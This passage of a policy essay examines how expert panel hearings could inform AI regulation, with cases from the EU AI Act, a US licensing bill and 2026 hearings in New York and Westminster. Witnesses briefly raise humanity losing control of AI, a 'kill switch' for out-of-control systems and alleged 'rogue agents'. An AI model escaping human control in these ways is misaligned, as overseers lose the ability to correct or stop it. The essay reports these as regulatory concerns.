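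The aspartame case partly supports the critics. The FDA asked its board both whether aspartame might cause tumours in rats and whether it should be on sale. The science court's design would have kept these questions separate. That would have made the disagreement clearer, but even a board that reported only on the tumours would have had to choose a background tumour rate, and Hayes would still have disagreed with its choice.

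An attempt to hold a science court in Minnesota in 1977 failed for another reason. Farmers were protesting against a high-voltage power line, and Governor Rudy Perpich suggested a science court on its effects on health and safety. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line. The two sides never agreed on terms, so the court never met.

No federal agency ran the experiment that the task force had planned. Judging by the Minnesota dispute, one reason may be that people whose main objection isn't factual have little to gain from a ruling confined to the facts. AI policy would have the same problem. Someone who thinks that no company should be allowed to build a superhuman system won't be satisfied by a finding on whether one model passed its cybersecurity test.

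### What reaches US regulators in written comments

American agencies usually make rules without any live questioning. They publish a proposal, invite written comments and have to consider them before issuing a final rule. They also ask for comments when gathering information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on AI from 40 such requests by ten federal agencies, and used language models to extract the sources the commenters cited.

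Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while comments of the same length from universities and from civil society groups cited more than nine. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to news articles.

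Preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 42% of the citations to research. All types of commenter cited them at similar rates once the analysis adjusted for differences between individual organisations. Regulators therefore receive new AI research quickly, but often before it has been peer reviewed.

Many commenters cited their own organisation's work, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Among cited works whose authors could be identified, 40% of those cited by universities were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict Tran and colleagues' statement that businesses most often referred to their own research. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints, which made up 64% of their self-citations.

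The study describes civil society groups as "honest brokers" who broaden the evidence, and businesses as advocates. Counting citations can't establish that, because a comment could cite 20 papers that all support one side, while a company could describe an important internal test without citing anything. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their sources or how the citations affected regulators.

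The results show that a regulator receives thousands of separate arguments, but nobody who cites a study has to answer its critics. A second round of comments limited to rebuttals would be much cheaper than a hearing, and Davis thought written rebuttals were among the parts of the Magnuson-Moss procedure that had worked. The agency could then invite experts to a panel on the few factual disagreements that remained important.

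### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel does not hold hearings. The Commission adopted detailed rules for it in March 2025 and invited applications for 60 places that June. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

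If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can eventually order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers would remove much of outside experts' disadvantage in access to confidential information.

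The Act entitles a developer to be heard before the Commission takes action against it, but it doesn't require the developer's experts and the Commission's experts to meet, write a joint statement or question each other. A developer could send a long written reply to an alert, and officials would have to work out for themselves which technical objections were sound.

Panel members must be independent of AI developers, which reduces partisanship but doesn't stop the members from sharing a mistaken assumption. Meeting with the developer's experts would help expose such an assumption, because the people who built the system have the knowledge and the motive to find an error in the alert. The panel could protect its independence by privately recording each member's estimate before and after the meeting.

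### Licensed verifiers in the United States

In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, June 2026), Gillian Hadfield describes a dispute over an AI model, with no neutral forum to hear it. She writes that the federal government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5 days after launch. Anthropic denied that the technique at issue was dangerous, and according to Hadfield the government had disclosed almost none of its evidence.

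Hadfield supports the Great American AI Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced. Under the bill, licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations would examine the most powerful models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would work with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts to set the acceptable level of risk. The verifiers would monitor risk continuously and report to the center at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

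The proposal was still a bill when Hadfield wrote, and she urged Congress to take it up. States including California and Connecticut were also considering bills, studies or pilots based on the same model. Hadfield helped develop that model, so her article is a good guide to what its supporters want but not an independent assessment.

The bill addresses one of the FTC's old problems by having the government define acceptable risk before a case begins. The court could then ask whether the evidence shows that a particular model exceeds that standard, rather than decide from scratch what "too dangerous" means. Whether a model exceeds a set standard is the sort of question that suits a panel hearing.

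The verifier's expert and the developer's expert could prepare a joint statement on the tests, and the judge could question them together. American judges already have broad control over how witnesses testify, and a request for an order blocking deployment would normally go to a judge without a jury. Congress therefore wouldn't need to create a new kind of court, but a clause in the bill encouraging panels would make judges more likely to use them.

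How a developer gets its verifier would matter more than the format of the hearing. If developers can choose and pay their own, they could look for the most lenient one, much as a party to a lawsuit may consult 30 experts and call one. Verifiers would know that they might lose customers over a strict finding. The government could instead assign verifiers at random from the licensed pool, or have a second verifier repeat a sample of each one's tests.

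A regulator that has licensed a verifier might also defend it too readily. The court should therefore be able to hear an expert who has seen the test records and has no connection with the developer, the verifier or the regulator.

### Which parts of the procedure would transfer

The table shows which features of a panel hearing could be used for each kind of AI decision, assuming the agency has the power to obtain the records at issue.

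| Decision | Parts worth using | Law needed | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or restricting one model | Expert conference, joint statement, joint questioning and limited cross-examination | A right to a hearing, and a chair separate from the officials who brought the case | A trained chair and a technical adviser who took no part in the investigation |
| Blocking a model in an emergency | Joint questioning on one or two urgent facts, with a full hearing soon afterwards | An expiry date for the emergency order, and closed sessions for sensitive evidence | Experts on call who already have permission to see secret material |
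| Making a rule for the industry | Written rebuttals, then a joint statement and panel on selected factual questions | In the US, no new law for a voluntary panel | Analysts who can find the main disagreements in the comments |
| Issuing a scientific warning | Private estimates, recorded dissent and a meeting with the developer's experts | A change to the advisory body's working rules | A secretariat, and evaluators who can test the model |

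The case for a panel is strongest when a regulator is deciding about a single model. The Australian tribunal that tried using panels in nearly 50 cases reviewed individual government decisions and was separate from the agencies that made them. A regulator could copy that separation by giving the hearing to an independent tribunal. If it keeps the hearing in-house, it should at least follow the FDA reform that ACUS proposed in 1971, under which the lawyers and staff who argued the agency's case could not help write its decision.

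If a model is helping people hack into hospitals, the regulator should be able to block it first and hold the hearing later, because an expert conference can take weeks. But the developer needs a fixed date for that hearing. Otherwise, the temporary order could stay in force until the model is no longer commercially viable, without anyone testing the evidence for the order.

When an agency makes general rules, it should be able to choose a panel but shouldn't have to hold one on every disputed point. US agencies already have that freedom. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that courts generally cannot force agencies to add procedures beyond those Congress requires. This ruling protects agencies from a repeat of the FDA's drawn-out peanut butter hearing, but it also lets an agency avoid a panel when it expects its own experts to do badly. A reasonable compromise would be to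 make the agency explain in writing why it refused a request for a panel on a specific, important fact.

Whoever makes the final decision should answer the panel's findings one by one. An official who wants to rely on new evidence, as Hayes did, should first send it to the experts and give them a short time to reply. This matters especially in AI, where a new model or test result is likely to appear between the hearing and the decision.

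Finding staff for panel hearings may be harder than making the legal arrangements. An agency that uses its best AI specialist to investigate a developer can't have the same person advise a neutral chair, so it needs at least two people with scarce and expensive skills. Smaller regulators could share a pool of advisers, provided that nobody advises on a case they have investigated. The FTC's experience also suggests funding outside groups, since an agency's own staff are unlikely to look as hard for flaws in its proposal as people who oppose it.

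## Panel hearings in legislatures

In a legislature, a "panel" is usually a group of witnesses who sit at the same table for one part of a hearing. They may disagree strongly, but they don't have to answer one another. A committee can also hear a dozen experts and publish nothing, whereas a court has to decide the case.

### How a committee's panel differs from a court's

In the US House of Representatives, the majority party on a committee chooses most of the witnesses, and the minority has the right to call its own on at least one day of the hearing. Each member has five minutes to question the witnesses, and questioning usually alternates between the parties. A committee of 30 can spend two and a half hours this way without pursuing any point for more than five minutes, so a witness can avoid an awkward fact by talking until the member's time runs out.

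Select committees in the British House of Commons are less rigid. Members usually agree in advance which topics each will ask about, and the chair can follow up on a poor answer. The committee may then publish a report, and the government commits to replying within two months.

| Step | Panel hearing in a court | Typical committee hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing witnesses | Each party chooses its expert | Committee members choose, often along party lines |
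| Preparation | The experts meet and sign a joint statement | Each witness sends a separate statement, and staff may write a briefing |
| Agenda | The points that the experts dispute | A broad subject or a group of bills |
| Questions | The judge puts each point to every expert | Each member chooses a subject and a witness |
| Replies | Experts comment on each other's answers and may question each other | A witness replies to another only if a member allows it |
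| Result | A reasoned decision | A report, a bill or nothing |

A California hearing in May 2025 followed the usual pattern. In CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), the chair tells the first expert, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, that two more experts will speak before members ask questions. The first panel covered automated decision systems, such as software that scores job applicants, and the second covered frontier AI. Narayanan is well known for doubting some predictions about superhuman AI, but he was on the panel about automated decision systems.

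*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a briefing by the staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, defines the main terms, cites its evidence and describes the risks of frontier models as speculative for now but possibly catastrophic. A briefing like this is useful to a legislator who is new to the subject. But unlike a joint statement, it isn't signed by experts and doesn't record which experts dispute which claims.

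The briefing also relies heavily on *AI Snake Oil*, a book that Narayanan co-wrote. Both the briefing and his testimony describe a Toronto system that left beaches open on most of the days when the water was unsafe. Legislators could easily have counted these as two sources that agreed, even though both accounts came from the same author. If experts had reviewed the briefing together, one of them could have pointed this out.

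### What research finds about committee hearings

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, is the largest study of congressional witnesses. It covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018, and compares how much analytical information different types of witness provided. Some types provided more than others, so a committee's choice of witnesses affects what it can learn. Partisan considerations influenced how much committees turned to outsiders and which ones they chose.

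Kevin Esterling's *Buying Expertise* (2007) examined the questioning in hearings on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, to study whether campaign contributions draw legislators' attention away from policy analysis. He concluded that they need not, because interest groups have reason to support legislators who can use expertise well. This is encouraging for AI hearings, although a legislator who understands the analysis may still use it only to support a donor's position.

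Members also use hearings to send political messages. In a 2021 study, Park had people rate a sample of statements from 12,820 House hearings for grandstanding, then trained software to score the rest. Grandstanding was more common among members with little power over legislation, such as those in the minority when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. She later found that members who grandstanded more tended to win a larger share of the vote at the next election.

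These studies measured who testified and what kinds of things people said. None compared what legislators believed after a hearing with a correct answer, so they don't show whether a different format would make legislators better informed. Park's results do suggest that taking speaking time away from members would lose some of them votes.

### New York: four answers to one question

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI with dozens of speakers and 14 scheduled panels, according to the Wall Street Journal's Dugan. The council was considering ten bills, including proposals for outside checks on AI systems, rewards for whistleblowers and a "kill switch" to shut down an out-of-control system.

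The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, testified at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin. She was sponsoring some of the bills and told reporters before the hearing that the council needed to pass them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after her office warned that it could subpoena them. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, received a subpoena but did not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

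Coxon made the most serious claim of the day, that humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of AI on the current path and that this could end in extinction. He gave a probability above 50% only for the loss of control, not for extinction. His estimate depends on what "the current path" means and how many years it covers. Press accounts don't mention anyone asking him how he reached it or what evidence would lower it, but they cover only a small part of a very long hearing.

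Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%. "None of these levels is remotely acceptable," she said. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026) reports the other three answers. Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company had worked on quantifying risks for four years and had published reports on how likely it thought certain threats were. Shane Cahill of Meta said he didn't want to be imprecise. Alice Friend of Google said nobody yet had a rigorous enough scientific basis for assigning precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks.

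Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). That fairly described what she had heard, since nobody had given her a number, but it left out a disagreement she could have explored. Graham thought that estimates of some threats were good enough to publish, while Friend doubted that the science could support precise ones. They may have had different threats in mind, or they may disagree about when an estimate is worth giving. A judge leading a panel would have asked Friend to comment on one of Anthropic's published figures.

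Someone should also have asked Dwyer a follow-up question. The number does matter, because if a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, a regulator has to know whether the real chance is above or below 1%. She did offer another standard, that developers shouldn't train a model without an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control. They could have asked what such a case would contain and whether OpenAI had one for the models it was training then.

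The companies had some reason to avoid giving a single figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, two informed groups still disagreed widely after eight weeks of discussion. Menin would probably have learned more by asking both them and Coxon for a range, a date and the main reason for their estimates.

The hearing did little to settle the risk question, but it was useful in other ways. Dwyer acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation were not enough to make AI safe, which is useful for a legislature to have on record from OpenAI. A panel of experts on capability evaluations would have had no reason to discuss this.

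### Westminster: a question that took three years to answer

Eight days later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a shorter hearing. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels at hourly intervals. The first had four safety researchers and former AI company employees, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate between AI systems in 2018. The second had representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the third had three officials, including Henry de Zoete, director of the government's AI Security Institute.

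*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (UK Parliament, 2026), the committee's account, explains that members put the first panel's evidence to the companies immediately, which is better than hearing the two groups weeks apart. But the critics had finished testifying by the time the companies replied, so only the MPs could challenge a weak reply, and they had about 15 minutes for each company.

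One factual question that did become clearer was whether a developer can withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. A House of Lords committee had asked Rob Sherman of Meta and Owen Larter, then at Microsoft, about this in 2023. PC Gamer's *Microsoft and Meta bosses were asked outright by a UK government committee* reports that Sherman said it depended on the technology and talked about guidance for responsible use, and that Larter didn't answer.

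Both men testified again in October 2026, Larter now for Google DeepMind, but this time their competitors gave the clearest answers. According to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company could stop training or deploying a model it controlled, but did not always control models that others hosted. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if a British security agency or the AI Security Institute produced convincing evidence of danger.

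Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that de Zoete, one of the officials, said his institute could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one the institute considered dangerous. Companies submit models to the institute voluntarily, and it doesn't certify them. So the MPs learned that withdrawing a model depends on who hosts it, and that no official could order a withdrawal.

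Separate panels worked here because the companies could explain their technical control and the officials their legal powers, and neither had to refute the other. The format was less suited to disputes about what a fact implies. Duff Gordon told the MPs that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not refuse enough requests and its alignment had not progressed enough. In LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he presents this as evidence that the company takes safety seriously. A critic could reply that the company had trained a model it couldn't make safe, and that only its own judgement had kept the model from the public. Both interpretations fit the facts. To choose between them, the MPs would have needed to know what the tests had found, who could have overruled the decision and how close the company had come to releasing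 the model.

The companies also disagreed about policy. Booth-Smith wanted mandatory rules, and Duff Gordon wanted some, starting with a duty to report incidents. Larter preferred to talk about standards, and Sherman welcomed Britain's existing industry-specific regulators. The chair, Liam Byrne, told Wired that he had wanted to expose these differences and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. The hearing did expose the differences. Byrne had distrusted self-regulation before the hearing, but the officials' answers gave his view some support.

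The committee later reported that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It also found that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely, which answers the question from 2023. The committee called for a new law and for a regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims and stop a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, with technical evidence from the AI Security Institute. This resembles the division between facts and policy in the American science court, but the committee also asked what right people should have to challenge the evidence, which a panel hearing could partly provide.

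British politicians continued to rely on the institute's opinion. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told another committee of MPs that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. He included the institute's uncertainty, which politicians often fail to do, but a prime minister is unlikely to know which experiments support such a judgement. To find that out, the MPs would have to question the institute's scientists, ideally alongside someone who disagrees with them.

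### The Senate's closed forums

The US Senate tried private discussion in 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums", closed to the public and the press, where senators heard from company leaders, researchers, trade unions and campaigners. At the first forum, in September, Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and he said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand. Senators can learn very little from such broad agreement, because people who want a licence for every large model and people who want a voluntary code could both raise their hands.

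The eighth forum, in December, covered risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Malo Bourgon, who runs an institute that considers extinction from AI likely on the present course, and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. This was closer to a panel of opposing experts than anything reported from New York or Westminster. Some participants published their written statements, but the group issued no joint statement showing whether the discussion had narrowed their disagreement.

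Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, urge the Senate not to repeat its closed-door forums when it meets in January 2027 under a new Democratic majority. They argue that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could check their claims, and that the Senate never released a full record. The forums led to a policy document that recommended spending on AI but included little about safeguards. They also believe the secrecy helped defeat several bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. They want public hearings early in the new Congress and a timetable for legislation.

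Hickok and Rotenberg's complaint about the missing record is hard to answer, but their claim about the bills is weaker. Congress also held public hearings on AI in 2023, and the bills still stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Neither Hickok nor Rotenberg is a neutral judge of the result, because both had objected to the forums in a letter to Schumer before the first one.

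There is a reasonable case for letting experts talk in private. A company scientist can admit a doubt without seeing it in a headline, and a senator can ask a basic question without looking foolish. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of its meetings would be published after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found signs of both conformity and more thorough preparation, and their measure of influence suggested that the effect of preparation was larger. The committee members were discussing their own decision and were not witnesses with a commercial interest, so senators should be more wary of secrecy than this evidence alone would suggest.

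Courts don't have to choose between private and public discussion, because experts confer in private before they produce a joint statement and appear at a public hearing. The Insight Forums had no joint statement or public hearing, and adding them would have answered most of Hickok and Rotenberg's objections.

### Four changes a committee could make

A joint statement would probably help most, and committees already do some of the work it requires. The Commons committee sent the companies ten questions on 22 September and asked for written replies before the hearing three weeks later. It could also have put its factual questions to Irving and the other critics, then had one expert from each side list where the answers differed and why. Colorado's water courts set a similar deadline for joint reports, so three weeks is tight but possible for a few narrow questions. The companies would have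 to send someone who understands the tests and is allowed to agree to a point without asking the legal department.

A neutral technical questioner could ask the follow-up questions that members miss. House rules already let committee staff question witnesses for up to an hour, divided equally between the parties' staff. In 2018 Republican senators brought in a prosecutor, Rachel Mitchell, to question Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused a Supreme Court nominee of sexual assault. Mitchell had to work in five-minute turns, with a Democratic senator speaking after each, which made it hard to build a line of questions. A technical questioner would need a continuous half-hour and the approval of both parties. In Britain, a select committee's specialist adviser could do the job. The AI Security Institute has the knowledge, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models and might hesitate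 to embarrass them.

Legislatures can seat opposing experts together at almost no cost, and this has worked before. In May 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, alongside the AI critic Gary Marcus. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked Altman about his worst fear and suggested that it might be the loss of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus later told the senators that he doubted this was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what it was. Blumenthal went back to Altman, who then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. The answer was still vague, but the senators would not have heard it if the two men had testified separately.

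UK Parliament's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) lists Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, and Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI, as witnesses on one panel. However, experts from different fields may talk about different things, so a committee should choose people who have studied the same question. It should also explain how common each view is among researchers, because hearing one witness from each side can make a field look evenly divided when it isn't.

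Written follow-up would keep unanswered questions from being dropped. American committees already send witnesses "questions for the record" after a hearing, but the answers often arrive when few people are paying attention. A committee could publish a list of unanswered questions, set a deadline, and send each reply to an opposing expert for comment. This would be easy at Westminster, where official transcripts number the questions. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), for example, numbers 43 questions in one session with three ministers. The Commons committee has promised to return to unanswered questions in its AI inquiry. Parliament took three years to learn when a developer can withdraw a model, and it might have learned sooner if the Lords committee had returned to its unanswered questions in 2023.

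### What politics would still defeat

These changes would help a committee that wants to find something out. Menin was sponsoring bills and Byrne wanted to show that self-regulation had failed, and both chose witnesses and questions that suited their purpose. That is legitimate, because elected politicians are supposed to have opinions and persuade people. But a chair with a bill to pass has little reason to want a joint statement in which her best witness admits that his main estimate is a guess. A chair who opposes regulation could use the same statement to argue that nothing is certain enough to act on.

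A hearing organised around three technical questions would give most members nothing to show their voters, and Park's research suggests that voters reward the grandstanding it would replace. Members might accept a technical session if they kept their own speaking time on another day. Congress could also pay for neutral expertise, as it did through its Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it stopped funding the office in 1995.

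Companies can weaken any hearing format by sending someone who can't answer the questions. All four companies in New York sent people who could discuss safety policy, but only Graham ran a team that tests models. When a council member asked why OpenAI had fired researchers who allegedly shared information about rogue agents, Dwyer said she had not been involved in the decision. A legislature can subpoena a company, but as SpaceX showed, enforcing the subpoena may take longer than the hearing. Even a well-informed witness could cite test records that nobody else had seen.

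A panel would be more useful to a legislature if it were held before members had taken sides and addressed a question that a bill has to answer anyway. For instance, a law that sets a time-horizon threshold has to state how to count cheating, and few voters have a view on that. The committee could ask a technical body to hold the panel, publish the joint statement and report back. It could then question the experts about whatever they still disputed. Members could still ignore the result, but the experts' agreed points would already be on the public record.
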